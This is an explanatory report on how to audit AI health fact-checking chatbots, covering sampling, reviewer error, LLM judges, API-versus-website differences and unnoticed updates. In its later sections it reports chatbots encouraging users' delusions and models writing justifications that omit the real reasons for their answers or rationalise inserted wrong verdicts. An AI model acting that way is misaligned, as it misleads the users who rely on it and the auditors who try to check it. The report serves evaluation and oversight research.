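Pu and colleagues compared the two routes by asking 50 patient questions through both ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.4, answers from different routes shared only 10.9% of their cited web pages, compared with 17% to 18% for repeated answers from the same route. The clinical content differed less, with an overlap in diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts of 0.586 between routes and 0.619 within them. The researchers didn't grade accuracy, but their results suggest that the route matters most when a correct verdict depends on finding one particular page, as it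 often did in Full Fact's trial.

### When the evidence is false

Web search can also lead a chatbot to bad evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to it. They took 203 questions from systematic reviews, each asking whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a particular treatment, and supplied the trials that answered it. They kept the trials' findings but replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

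Nine models answered, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the trials, they often chose "uncertain" for the altered questions. With the trials, they mostly gave the answer that had been right for the original treatment, treating substitutes such as mustard gas as if they were drugs. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little, and altering the treatment still raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. When the supposed treatment was toxic, up to 80% of the written reasoning gave no indication that anything was wrong.

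The questions asked what the supplied studies showed, so a model that reports this accurately has partly done its job. Mo and colleagues accept that following the evidence provided is usually desirable, and they don't prescribe at what point a model should stop following it. But a fact checker has to decide whether a claim is true, which includes deciding whether to believe a study. The medical checker CER passes abstracts from its search to a language model, so if that model behaved like the ones tested, a forged or badly flawed abstract could determine the verdict.

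The experiment doesn't show how often a search would return such evidence, and none of the models is more recent than 2025. But the Philadelphia Inquirer describes a real example. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fake studies of it online, one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were citing the condition as real.

Real sources can also be misleading. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Stem cell treatment has links to all three conditions, so these providers may have a commercial interest.

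### Separating the systems from the tests

The table lists the main tests in the order in which they began.

| Test | Question wording | Age of models or answers | Who judged | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | Prompts written to invite bad advice | February 2025 | Two experts per topic | Could lead to harm or an ineffective treatment | 49.6% problematic |
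| Kouzy and colleagues | Scripts for or against a cancer treatment | March to September 2025 | GPT-5-mini | Low safety score or critical failure | 14.4% or 5.1%, depending on slant |
| Hu and colleagues | Real searches and reworded versions | April 2025 | Three coders | AI Overview inconsistent with the snippet | 32.3% inconsistent |
| Mo and colleagues | Trial questions with the treatment replaced | Models from 2025 or earlier | Match with the original answer | Accepting implausible evidence | Models mostly accepted it |
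| Full Fact | Neutral questions about new claims | From February 2026 | Full Fact's staff | Major factual error | 39 errors, no rate |
| Siebielec and Raciborski | Multiple choice | March 2026 | Website's answer key | Wrong option | 2% to 14% wrong |
| Xiao and colleagues | Patients' questions | July 2026 | Two blinded physicians | Failed on accuracy, safety, warning signs or urgency | 12% to 26% unacceptable |

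Differences between systems are clearest within a single test, where the same raters score every model on the same questions. ChatGPT-5.5 led Grok 4.1 by 14 points on respiratory questions, which is good evidence that it gave better advice on that subject. Among the models that Kouzy and colleagues tested, the best three each had an unsafe response rate of 0.8%, while two open models exceeded 35%, a gap very unlikely to come from the scoring alone.

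The same chatbot can seem much more or less reliable depending on how an auditor tests it and what the auditor counts as an error. Changing a few words in a script nearly tripled the rate of unsafe conversations, and counting only harmful statements as errors left the wrist injury study with none.

The drop from 49.6% problematic answers in February 2025 to between 12% and 26% unacceptable ones in July 2026 is harder to interpret. The models improved between those dates, and their makers worked on health in particular, so some of the drop is probably real. But the later questions were fairer, and the physicians applied a different standard. Researchers could separate these effects by putting Tiller's 50 prompts to current chatbots and having the same kind of experts rate the old and new answers together, without knowing which were which.

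Fuller reporting would also make tests easier to compare, which is the purpose of *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025). For fact checking, however, the main gap is in what the tests measure. None of the seven gives separate rates for missing false health claims and for flagging true ones as false, so a chatbot that wrongly dismissed true warnings could do well on several of them.

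## How would an auditor measure a checker's errors in use?

A reply bot might issue 100,000 health verdicts a month, 5,000 of them on claims where a mistake could do severe harm. If clinicians have time to judge only a few hundred, an auditor has to choose those carefully and use them to estimate the bot's errors on the rest. None of the tests described so far covers this whole process, but researchers have tried most of the steps on related systems, including software that sorts cancer reports or checks claims about heart disease.

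### Setting the pass mark

The auditor should begin by writing a plan that names the product (the public bot, not the API), the month and the languages. The plan should define which posts count as health claims, what counts as an error and what result counts as a pass. In this example, the bot passes if the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of its high-severity verdicts and fewer than 10% of its other verdicts are wrong.

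Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of an error can matter in *One note in three*. They ran 142 medical consultations through three AI scribes, products that write a doctor's notes, and used language models to look for errors in the resulting 565 notes. Other models then decided whether each suspected error was real. When told to reject any finding they could defensibly refute, the reviewing models upheld 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors. With a more lenient instruction and no other changes, they upheld 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

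The strict standard may have been too strict. A physician upheld 20 of the 21 errors that met it, but also thought that all nine rejected under it in the same batch were genuine. An auditor who chose the standard after seeing the results could therefore report almost any figure in that range.

### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample of 400 verdicts would estimate the overall error rate reasonably well, but only about 20 of those verdicts would be high-severity. When a random sample of *n* verdicts contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n* (the rule of three). So even if the bot got all 20 right, the limit on its high-severity error rate would be about 15%, which would allow 750 dangerous mistakes a month.

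The auditor should instead divide the verdicts into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. If a sample of 300 from the 5,000 high-severity verdicts contains no errors, the upper limit on their error rate falls to 1%, or 50 mistakes a month. If 1% of the verdicts were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%, so the bot can make one mistake in the sample and still pass. The test is demanding, because a bot that was wrong on only 0.5% of high-severity claims, well within the pass mark, would fail it 44% of the time. The company could fairly ask for a larger sample, but it should ask before the audit starts.

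The rule of three also assumes that the verdicts are independent, but people often ask a reply bot about the same viral claim. If the 300 verdicts covered only 60 different claims, and the bot always gave the same answer to the same claim, a sample with no errors would put the upper limit on the error rate at 5% rather than 1%. Fox and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because many of their suspected errors came from the same consultations. Allowing for this widened the 95% interval for the share of suspected errors that were upheld from 9.7–11.3% to 8.9–12.1%.

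Physicians can't grade all 100,000 claims to find the 5,000 high-severity verdicts, so software would have to sort them first, and it will put some dangerous claims in the wrong group. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, used language models to sort 56,198 web pages by how urgently they needed expert review. Another model then examined 300 of the low-priority pages and flagged 100. Möller had deliberately chosen pages that were likely to have problems, and no human checked the flags, so the share of all low-priority pages with problems could be much lower than a third. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the low-priority group is safe. Physicians in the bot audit should regrade the severity of every sampled claim, including those the software labeled ordinary.

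The auditor may also want to stratify verdicts by number of views. Suppose the 1,000 most-viewed verdicts receive half of all views, and 4% of them are wrong, compared with 12% of the rest. Then 11.9% of verdicts are wrong, but wrong verdicts receive only 8% of views. The first figure is more relevant to people who ask the bot questions, and the second to people who see its answers while scrolling.

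All of this requires a list of the bot's real verdicts to sample from, which outsiders often can't get. An auditor without one can submit claims to the bot, but the resulting error rate applies only to those claims.

### Scoring as in a clinical trial

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes an audit at the cancer registry in British Columbia. Each year, older software flags about 127,000 pathology reports as describing tumours that the registry should record, and about 38,000 of those flags are wrong. The registry trained a language model to find the wrong flags and wanted to know whether it was as good as the specialists who had been doing this by hand.

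The audit was designed as an equivalence trial, a type of clinical trial that tests whether two treatments work about equally well. In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that there is no difference and look for evidence of one. A company could pass that kind of audit just by keeping the sample small, because a small sample rarely reveals a difference. In an equivalence trial, researchers assume that the model and the specialists differ by at least a set margin, and the model passes only if the data rule this out, which is harder with a small sample.

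Gondara and colleagues set the margin at 2 percentage points and calculated how many reports they needed:

sample size = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.96) / margin)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the specialists' expected accuracy, and the two values of 1.96 reflect how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor will accept. With *p* at 98%, the formula gives 1,506 reports. An audit of health claims would need a larger sample because experts are less accurate on them. If clinicians were right 90% of the time, the auditor would need about 6,900 claims for a 2-point margin and about 1,100 for a 5-point margin.

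The specialists classified each report without seeing how any software had classified it. In tests during development, the model had been right on 98% of the reports that belonged in the registry and 90% of those that didn't. In the audit, it was right on 85% and 70%, respectively. The team traced the failure partly to training data that contained too many rare types of report, and partly to cut-offs tuned on the development data. They retrained a simpler model on randomly chosen reports, and it passed a second audit.

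This design has two weaknesses that an auditor of fact checkers should avoid. The sample contained only reports that the older software had flagged, so the audit could not reveal tumours that the software had missed. Sampling only the claims that a bot called false would hide every false claim that it accepted. The audit also compared the model with specialists while using the specialists' own answers as the reference standard, so any mistake they made counted against the model. A fairer audit would have a separate expert panel judge the claims, then compare the verdicts of both the bot and a working fact-checker with the panel's.

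Fact checking needs the same blinding, and clinicians should assess the bot's justification only after they have recorded their own verdict.

### Weighting the strata

Suppose that the auditor samples 300 high-severity verdicts and 400 others, with these invented results.

| | High severity | Other | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts issued | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Verdicts sampled | 300 | 400 | 700 |
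| Errors found | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Error rate in the sample | 0% | 12% | 6.9% |
| Verdicts that each sampled one represents | 16.7 | 237.5 | |
| Estimated errors in the month | 0 | 11,400 | 11,400 |

Dividing 48 errors by 700 verdicts gives an error rate of 6.9%. This is much too low because high-severity verdicts, on which the bot made no errors, make up 43% of the sample but only 5% of the month's verdicts. Weighting each stratum by its share of the month gives 0.05 × 0% + 0.95 × 12% = 11.4%. Mistakes in the first sort also matter because of these weights. If physicians find one dangerous error among the 400 ordinary verdicts, it represents about 238 in the month.

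Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used the same method on a real medical checker. Their system splits a chatbot's answer about heart disease into single claims and checks each one against European guidelines. To estimate how many wrong claims it accepted, they had a second model, GPT-5.4, recheck 300 accepted claims, and it flagged 11. A physician then reviewed all 11, plus 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. The physician found three errors among the 11 and two among the 89. That is 5% of the claims reviewed, but flagged claims were overrepresented in the review. After weighting to correct for this, the estimated share of accepted claims that were wrong is 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

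### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

The count of 48 errors in the worked example is only as reliable as the judgements of the people who found them. If three clinicians judge each high-severity claim and resolve their disagreements, and one clinician judges each of the other claims, the work takes about 433 hours at 20 minutes per judgement.

Suppose also that a clinician working alone catches 90% of the bot's real errors, but wrongly marks 5% of its correct verdicts as errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the share of verdicts marked as errors is 0.90*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 12% and solving for *e* gives:

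*e* = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.2%

The estimate for the month falls from 11,400 wrong verdicts to about 7,800. Of the 48 verdicts that the clinicians marked as errors, about 18 were probably correct. With reviewers like these, the uncorrected figure is too high whenever the true error rate is below one third, because the reviewers then check many correct verdicts and mark some of them as errors.

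The same problem would ruin the high-severity result if only one clinician had judged those claims. Even if the bot were perfect, that clinician would on average mark about 15 of the 300 verdicts as errors, so the panel has to examine every apparent error in that group. If the panel itself catches only 90% of real errors, the upper limit on the error rate for a sample with no errors found rises from 1.0% to 1.1%.

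The correction formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models and show how to calculate the uncertainty. The auditor has to estimate the 90% and 5% by comparing the single clinicians with the full panel on a set of verdicts. If that set contains 100 wrong verdicts and 100 correct ones, a simplified version of their formula gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 14% for the bot's error rate. The bot's estimated error rate of 8.2% is below the 10% limit, but the bot hasn't passed, because the auditor can't rule out a rate above 10%.

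Lee and colleagues also show that the mix of correct and wrong verdicts in this comparison set affects the width of the interval. With 180 correct verdicts and 20 wrong ones, the interval would narrow to about 3% to 13%, with no extra work for the panel. The corrected rate is more sensitive to the 5% than to the 90%, because most of the bot's verdicts are correct. If clinicians actually marked 8% of correct verdicts as errors, rather than 5%, the corrected rate would be only 4.9%.

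Some reference standards are much worse than the one in this example. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. Its creators had used GPT-4 to help produce the answers. Ye and colleagues recalculated them with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and estimated that at least 27% of the 1,047 original answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein.

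Physicians then independently worked out 50 of the most disputed answers. They agreed with the recalculated answer on 37 and the original on 10. Ye and colleagues chose these cases for disagreement, so the shares don't apply to the whole test. Newer models' accuracy appeared 16 to 23 points lower when graded against the original answers than against the revised ones. The size of that gap is uncertain because most of the revised answers came from a model. Still, an auditor who used the original answers would have blamed the models for many errors that were in the answer key.

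### Why the mix of claims matters

A checker can judge true and false claims equally well, yet its "false" verdicts can still be unreliable. Suppose a checker's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The table shows how it would judge 1,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims it rejects | True claims it rejects | Share of "false" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
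| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 92% | 828 | 8 | 99% |

The last row resembles the archives of professional fact-checkers, where only 8% of verdicts are "true". The middle row is closer to the posts that people ask Grok about, roughly half of which seem to be true. A company that tested its checker on an archive could truthfully say that 99% of its "false" verdicts were right, but on X one in ten of those verdicts would be wrong.

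The cardiology checker's situation resembled the first row because most of the claims it examined were correct. It flagged claims as wrong 606 times, but Masimov and colleagues found that only 284 of these flags (47%) identified real errors. The published totals imply that it flagged only about 2% of the correct claims, but there were so many correct claims that the mistaken flags outnumbered the right ones. The checker also rewrote the claims it rejected, and in 15 cases it made a correct claim wrong.

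The checker's error rate among accepted claims was only 3.2%, but that still implies about 452 wrong claims among the 14,274 it accepted, compared with the 284 it caught. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong claims it caught, was therefore only about 39%, and could have been anywhere from 23% to 75% because the 3.2% is uncertain. An auditor should report sensitivity and specificity along with the share of claims that were false, so that readers can work out how far to trust each kind of verdict.

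### Repeats, rewordings and translations

An error rate based on one answer per claim doesn't show how much a checker's answers vary. Masimov and colleagues ran their system three times on the same questions. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Some of this variation came from the chatbot, which wrote new answers each time and may not have repeated a given error. An auditor of a reply bot can avoid this problem by submitting exactly the same claim several times.

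The auditor should count each of those answers separately. If a bot endorses sodium bromide as a salt substitute one time in 20, about 50 of every 1,000 people who ask would get that dangerous answer, because each person sees only one. A majority vote over five attempts would hide this error, since it would almost always be right.

The auditor should also reword the claims. "Suddenly stopping a blood thinner can lead to a stroke" should get the same verdict when a user phrases it as a worried question, and the opposite verdict when the user says that stopping suddenly carries no risk of a stroke. Versions that hint at the answer the user wants are especially useful, since slanted wording made chatbots much less safe in the cancer treatment study. These tests add little work because the panel has to judge each claim only once. The auditor can then count how many verdicts change when they shouldn't.

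Translations take more work. A bilingual clinician has to confirm that each translated claim keeps its meaning, and the right verdict may depend on the country, as it does for claims about vaccination schedules. Running the checker on the same claims in each language shows whether it is worse in some of them. The auditor also needs real questions from speakers of each language, because they may ask about different remedies.

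### Checking sources, search and judgement

A correct verdict can still have a justification that its sources don't support. Software can check whether a cited page exists and whether a quotation appears on it. In Möller's audit, software found the quoted passage on the web page for 31,347 of 35,998 records, but this confirmed only that the words were there. A clinician still has to decide whether the source is sound and covers the same patients, treatment and outcome as the claim. For example, a trial in which people took vitamin C every day is not evidence about taking it once a cold has started.

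To find out whether a wrong verdict came from the search or from the checker's judgement, the auditor can submit the claim twice, first as a user would and then with the panel's evidence attached. If the second verdict is right, the search probably caused the error, and if it is still wrong, the checker probably misjudged the evidence. Masimov and colleagues instead changed only the search. Their checker caught 42 or 43 of the 59 confirmed errors with three of the search settings, and 47 when they limited the search to the relevant section of the right guideline.

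Search made a much larger difference in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale. Without search, the standard models' F1 scores, averaged across the six ratings, were about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the Gemini models' scores. The researchers' own search tool, which supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, raised scores by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

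DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation was access to the right information, not their ability to reason about it. The experiment supports the point about access better than the point about reasoning, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the answer. The claims were also political, and the models date from early 2025 or before. In a medical version of this test, the auditor should supply the studies but remove any fact-checker's verdict.

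### Searching for failures with FACT-AUDIT

A random sample shows how often a checker fails, but it may contain few examples of any particular weakness. *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for weaknesses. One copy of GPT-4o lists types of claim, another writes test claims of each type, a third checks their quality, and a fourth grades the answers from the model under test. A fifth uses the grades so far to write harder claims. The first copy then adds new types of claim that the model is likely to get wrong, and the cycle repeats. Testing one model costs about $25 and takes six hours.

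The grader scores both the verdict and the justification from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or below counts as a failure. GPT-4o did best of the 13 models, failing on 12.0% of claims. In about 30% of those failures, its verdict was right but its justification was poor. In one case, it correctly accepted that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day but gave this as 91 centimetres, which is 36 inches. The grader can be harsh. It also failed a model that correctly called alligators in New York's sewers an urban legend, because the explanation was slightly misleading and cited too little evidence.

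FACT-AUDIT can also help to separate errors of knowledge from errors of judgement, because only some of its claims come with evidence. GPT-4o failed on 23.1% of claims without evidence and 10.6% of those with it.

None of these figures is an error rate in use, because FACT-AUDIT is designed to find claims that a model gets wrong. In principle, an auditor could correct for this by weighting each result by how common that kind of claim is in real use, relative to the test. The weights of 16.7 and 237.5 in the worked example make the same kind of correction, but they are known because the auditor chose the sample sizes. Lin and colleagues have no way to calculate theirs and leave them out. FACT-AUDIT is therefore more useful for discovering what kinds of claim a checker gets wrong than for measuring its error rate. The auditor can then look for those kinds of claim in a random sample of real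 verdicts to see how much they matter.

### When an AI does the judging

Language models could score all 100,000 verdicts for much less than clinicians would charge to score 700. The auditor could then compare the models' scores with clinicians' scores on a smaller set of verdicts and use the same formula to correct the result. However, models used this way can make mistakes that are hard to detect.

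In FACT-AUDIT, GPT-4o wrote the claims and reference answers, graded the responses, and ranked first among the 13 models tested. It may well have been the best of them, but it could have made the same factual error in a reference answer and in its own response, then graded that response as correct. Human annotators accepted 90% of its reference answers and 89% of its grades, which leaves enough errors to affect close rankings.

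Using a different model as the judge helps only partly. When Masimov and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 235 claims that their checker had wrongly rejected, it made the same mistake on 113 of them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that taking a majority vote over several runs of one model doesn't solve the problem either, because every run may misread a scoring rule in the same way. Möller found that two models agreed on 75.8% of the cases compared (kappa 0.53), but stresses that this measures consistency, not correctness.

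The choice of judge can also change the result. Under the same strict instructions, one model that Fox and colleagues used found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes, and another found them in 54.8%. A judge's accuracy may also vary between types of claim, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for separate error rates in different parts of the data. In the bot audit, clinicians should therefore check the AI judge separately on high-severity claims.

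*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether they corrected their results, how many human judgements they used to do so, and which sources of uncertainty their intervals cover. It also warns against using one set of human judgements to correct several models' scores without justification, since a judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than another's.

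AI judges are probably most useful for choosing which verdicts clinicians should review. In the cardiology study, the physician found errors in 27% of the accepted claims that the second model disputed, compared with 2% of the other accepted claims. An auditor could send the panel every disputed verdict and a random sample of undisputed ones, then weight the two groups as before.

### Testing again as the checker changes

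To keep up with drift, Gondara and colleagues divide their sample into 12 parts and have specialists review one each month. This spreads out the work and can reveal a large problem early, but it is less suitable for rare errors. Dividing 300 high-severity verdicts over a year leaves 25 a month, and finding no errors in a month would only show that the error rate is below about 12%. The auditor would need the full year to bring that limit down to 1%, and the result would still be an average over every version of the bot that ran that year.

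Small changes are also hard to detect in fresh samples. With 400 ordinary verdicts in each of two months, the error rate would have to change by about 4.5 percentage points before the auditor could be confident that the change wasn't due to chance. The auditor can detect smaller changes by submitting the same claims each month, because their difficulty stays constant. The auditor should keep these claims secret, so that the company can't tune the bot to them, and update the reference verdicts when the medical evidence changes. Fresh samples are still necessary, because a fixed set leaves out any new topics people start asking about.

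An AI judge can get the direction of a change wrong. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which an update raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge approves 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style differs, and it approves 5% of bad answers from both. The measured score therefore falls by a quarter of a percentage point. Scoring more answers with the same judge would not fix this, so clinicians would have to check a sample from each version.

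The auditor may not know when the version changed. Fox and colleagues had no version number for any of the three AI scribes they tested, so they could identify the versions only by date. An auditor in that position should record when the bot issued each verdict and rerun the fixed set often, because a sudden shift in the bot's answers can reveal an unannounced update.

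## What stops outsiders from auditing a checker they cannot see into?

An auditor could answer most of their questions with a random sample of a checker's real verdicts, but often only the company that runs the checker can draw one. Outsiders usually have to rely on their own test questions and the checker's explanations. The checker can change at any time, and its explanations may not describe how it reached its verdicts.

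### Private conversations leave no outside record

The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never found out exactly what ChatGPT had told him. In their 2026 essay on invisible risks, DeVerna and colleagues argue that this is normal. A clinician's bad advice is recorded in the patient's chart, a harmful drug generates adverse-event reports, and a misleading advertisement stays where regulators can see it. But a chatbot's answer leaves no record outside the company, and AI companies offer researchers no API for collecting and studying users' conversations.

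The people harmed may not notice either. A chatbot that wrongly calls a symptom harmless sounds as confident as one that is right, so a patient whose diagnosis comes months late may never connect the delay with the chatbot. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a checker is safe. DeVerna and colleagues think such harms are even less likely to surface among people who have little follow-up care.

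Without records, an auditor can't say how often a private chatbot gives dangerous verdicts in real use, or how many people act on them. This is less of a problem with reply bots, which answer in public, and that is one reason so much outside research on checkers concerns X. An auditor could get some chatbot records by asking volunteers to donate their saved conversations. But volunteers may ask different questions from other people, and someone who doesn't suspect the chatbot has no reason to come forward.

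DeVerna and colleagues recommend a right for users to obtain their own health conversations, continuing access for independent researchers to the systems in use, and a reporting scheme like the one for drug side effects. The first measure could have let the doctors see what ChatGPT told their patient, but an auditor would need the researchers' access to estimate how often such answers occur.

### The API is a different product

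Auditors who can't sample real conversations have to submit claims themselves, and the API is the cheapest way to do so. But Grok's bot on X agreed with fact-checkers less often than Grok did through the API, so an API audit can misjudge the checker the public uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the same system as the public.

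Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured the difference more carefully. They sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat website, within seconds of each other, and repeated each question five times. The questions came from nine general tests of knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery, not from health claims. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and its answers were slightly more consistent.

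A gap of that size could decide an audit. If a checker passes only when fewer than 2% of its high-severity verdicts are wrong, an API test that overstates its accuracy by 3 points can't show whether it passes. But the API is good enough for rough comparisons. The API and website rankings were almost identical on a test where the systems' scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but had little in common where all the scores were between 92% and 96%.

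An auditor can't correct for the gap just by subtracting 3.4 points, because it varied widely between systems and tests and sometimes reversed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which a simulated user explored delusions and conspiracy theories, including some about vaccines. ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. OpenAI's documentation had presented the API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models.

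Wang and colleagues tried to make the API's answers match the website's by adding published copies of the companies' hidden instructions to their requests. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's but barely changed the difference in accuracy. Other causes could include the software that chooses which model answers, filters applied afterwards, or a different version of the model. They had also turned off web search where they could, so a fact checker that searches the web could also differ for that reason.

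Auditors can avoid the problem by testing the website itself. Wang and colleagues released a tool that automates this, and limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, an auditor could put 700 claims to a chatbot five times each in about 70 hours. A company could make this easier by offering auditors an API that behaves exactly like its product, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend.

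### Changes without notice

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results on the same 14 opening prompts from SpiralBench, an earlier test by one of the co-authors. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed bad behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, about ten times as often as good behaviour, such as challenging one. By October, the proportions had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and GPT-5 did the grading for this comparison. But ChatGPT-4o showed no such reversal, so a general change in the testing is a less likely explanation.

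An auditor who repeats a test and gets a different result may not know whether the first result was wrong or the checker has changed. The company could have replaced the model, rewritten its instructions or changed how it searches. The web pages that the checker finds may also have changed without the company doing anything. This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because a company can answer almost any finding by saying that it has since updated the product, and an outsider can't test the old version to check.

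A dated public list of changes would let auditors match each result to a version. To reproduce a result, they would also need access to old versions for a fixed period, perhaps a year. They would need copies of the pages the checker retrieved too, because a search next month may return different evidence.

### Closed data and terms of use

Even public verdicts are hard to study if researchers can't see how they spread. DeVerna and colleagues say that social media platforms have withdrawn much of the access that once made such research possible. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking misinformation, despite pleas from researchers and journalists. AI has made this worse by making users' posts valuable as training data, which gives platforms more reason to guard them. Without figures on who saw a verdict, an auditor can count a reply bot's errors but can't estimate how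 many people each one reached. EU law gives researchers some rights to platform data, but DeVerna and colleagues say that compliance has fallen well short.

Testing the product directly can also break the company's rules. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may forbid automated use of a chatbot's website, even for research, and that anyone repeating their work may face legal or practical barriers. A company could suspend a researcher's accounts halfway through a study. Researchers who fear this may test by hand, which limits the sample, or return to the API, whose answers differ from the product's.

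Paid auditors can settle these terms in a contract, but independent ones need protection from the company they are testing. One remedy is a safe harbour, a binding promise that the company will not sue or suspend people who test its product in good faith. The promise would need conditions, and Wang and colleagues' precautions are a reasonable start. They limited how often they sent questions, used accounts created for the study and collected no real users' data. A company can easily withdraw a promise in its terms of service, so a law would protect researchers better.

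### Why a justification doesn't explain the verdict

A checker's justification may not show how it reached its verdict, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that omits the real reason. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on models that grade other models' writing, summarises experiments in which hints influenced models' answers. The models often left the hints out of their explanations, and more recent reasoning models also rarely mentioned them.

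*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which models answer medical exam questions and explain their reasoning step by step. The researchers then blank out one step at a time and ask again, counting a step as a cause of the answer only if the answer changes. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of the steps passed this test, and removing a step improved answers about as often as it harmed them.

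The other 90% may still have had an effect. If two steps make the same point, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. The questions were also multiple choice, so a step could have affected the model's confidence without changing which option it picked. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that every reason a model lists helped cause its answer.

A checker may even justify a verdict that it would not have chosen. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tests a fact-checking model that can fill in text in any order, which let the researchers insert a wrong verdict and have the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In most of the other cases, it supported the wrong verdict with bad logic or invented facts. When the researchers then made the model choose a verdict from these corrupted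 justifications, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, so a justification can also influence a verdict. The percentages may differ for ordinary chatbots, which write from beginning to end.

An auditor therefore can't use the justification alone to diagnose an error or to confirm that a correct verdict wasn't luck. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a model can answer a clinical question correctly while citing concepts that had no effect on its answer. Suppose that a checker rejects "sodium bromide is a safe substitute for table salt" and cites bromide poisoning, but would reject any claim containing the words "safe substitute", including true ones. An auditor can discover this from outside by changing the claim and seeing whether the verdict changes. Testing whether a particular study affected the verdict is harder, because the auditor must be able to remove it from the evidence.

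Outsiders can't fully audit a checker by reading its citations. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), which examines AI shopping advice, found that the sources a system displays are not a complete record of what its search returned. An auditor who reads only the displayed sources may never learn that the search also returned a better study that the checker didn't use.

Readers may not need to know what happened inside the model if the justification helps them spot a wrong verdict. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) notes that there is no standard measure of whether a justification helps in this way, and proposes comparing how well people can judge an answer with and without it.

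### What a warrant would record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that a checker should produce a "warrant", a record, separate from the verdict, that someone else can check. It would show which document settled the question, what would have to be different for the verdict to change, and whether the same claim in other words would have received the same verdict. They point out that without such a record, a checker's confident mistakes look exactly like its correct answers.

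Kekatos and colleagues give the example of the claim that unemployment in Cyprus fell by 10% during 2025. The warrant would first establish what the claim means, including which workers, which measure and which edition of the official figures it refers to. It would then show the two figures and the calculation, so that anyone could repeat it. Existing software can do the calculation, but they found no method that reliably establishes the meaning.

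A medical warrant would be harder to produce, because a verdict about a treatment rarely follows from one calculation. For the claim "Taking vitamin C regularly shortens colds slightly", the warrant might contain the following.

| Part of the warrant | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Adults who take vitamin C every day before they catch a cold, compared with adults who take a placebo |
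| Evidence | The systematic review that settled the question, its date and the passage used |
| Search | The database, the search terms, the date and every document returned |
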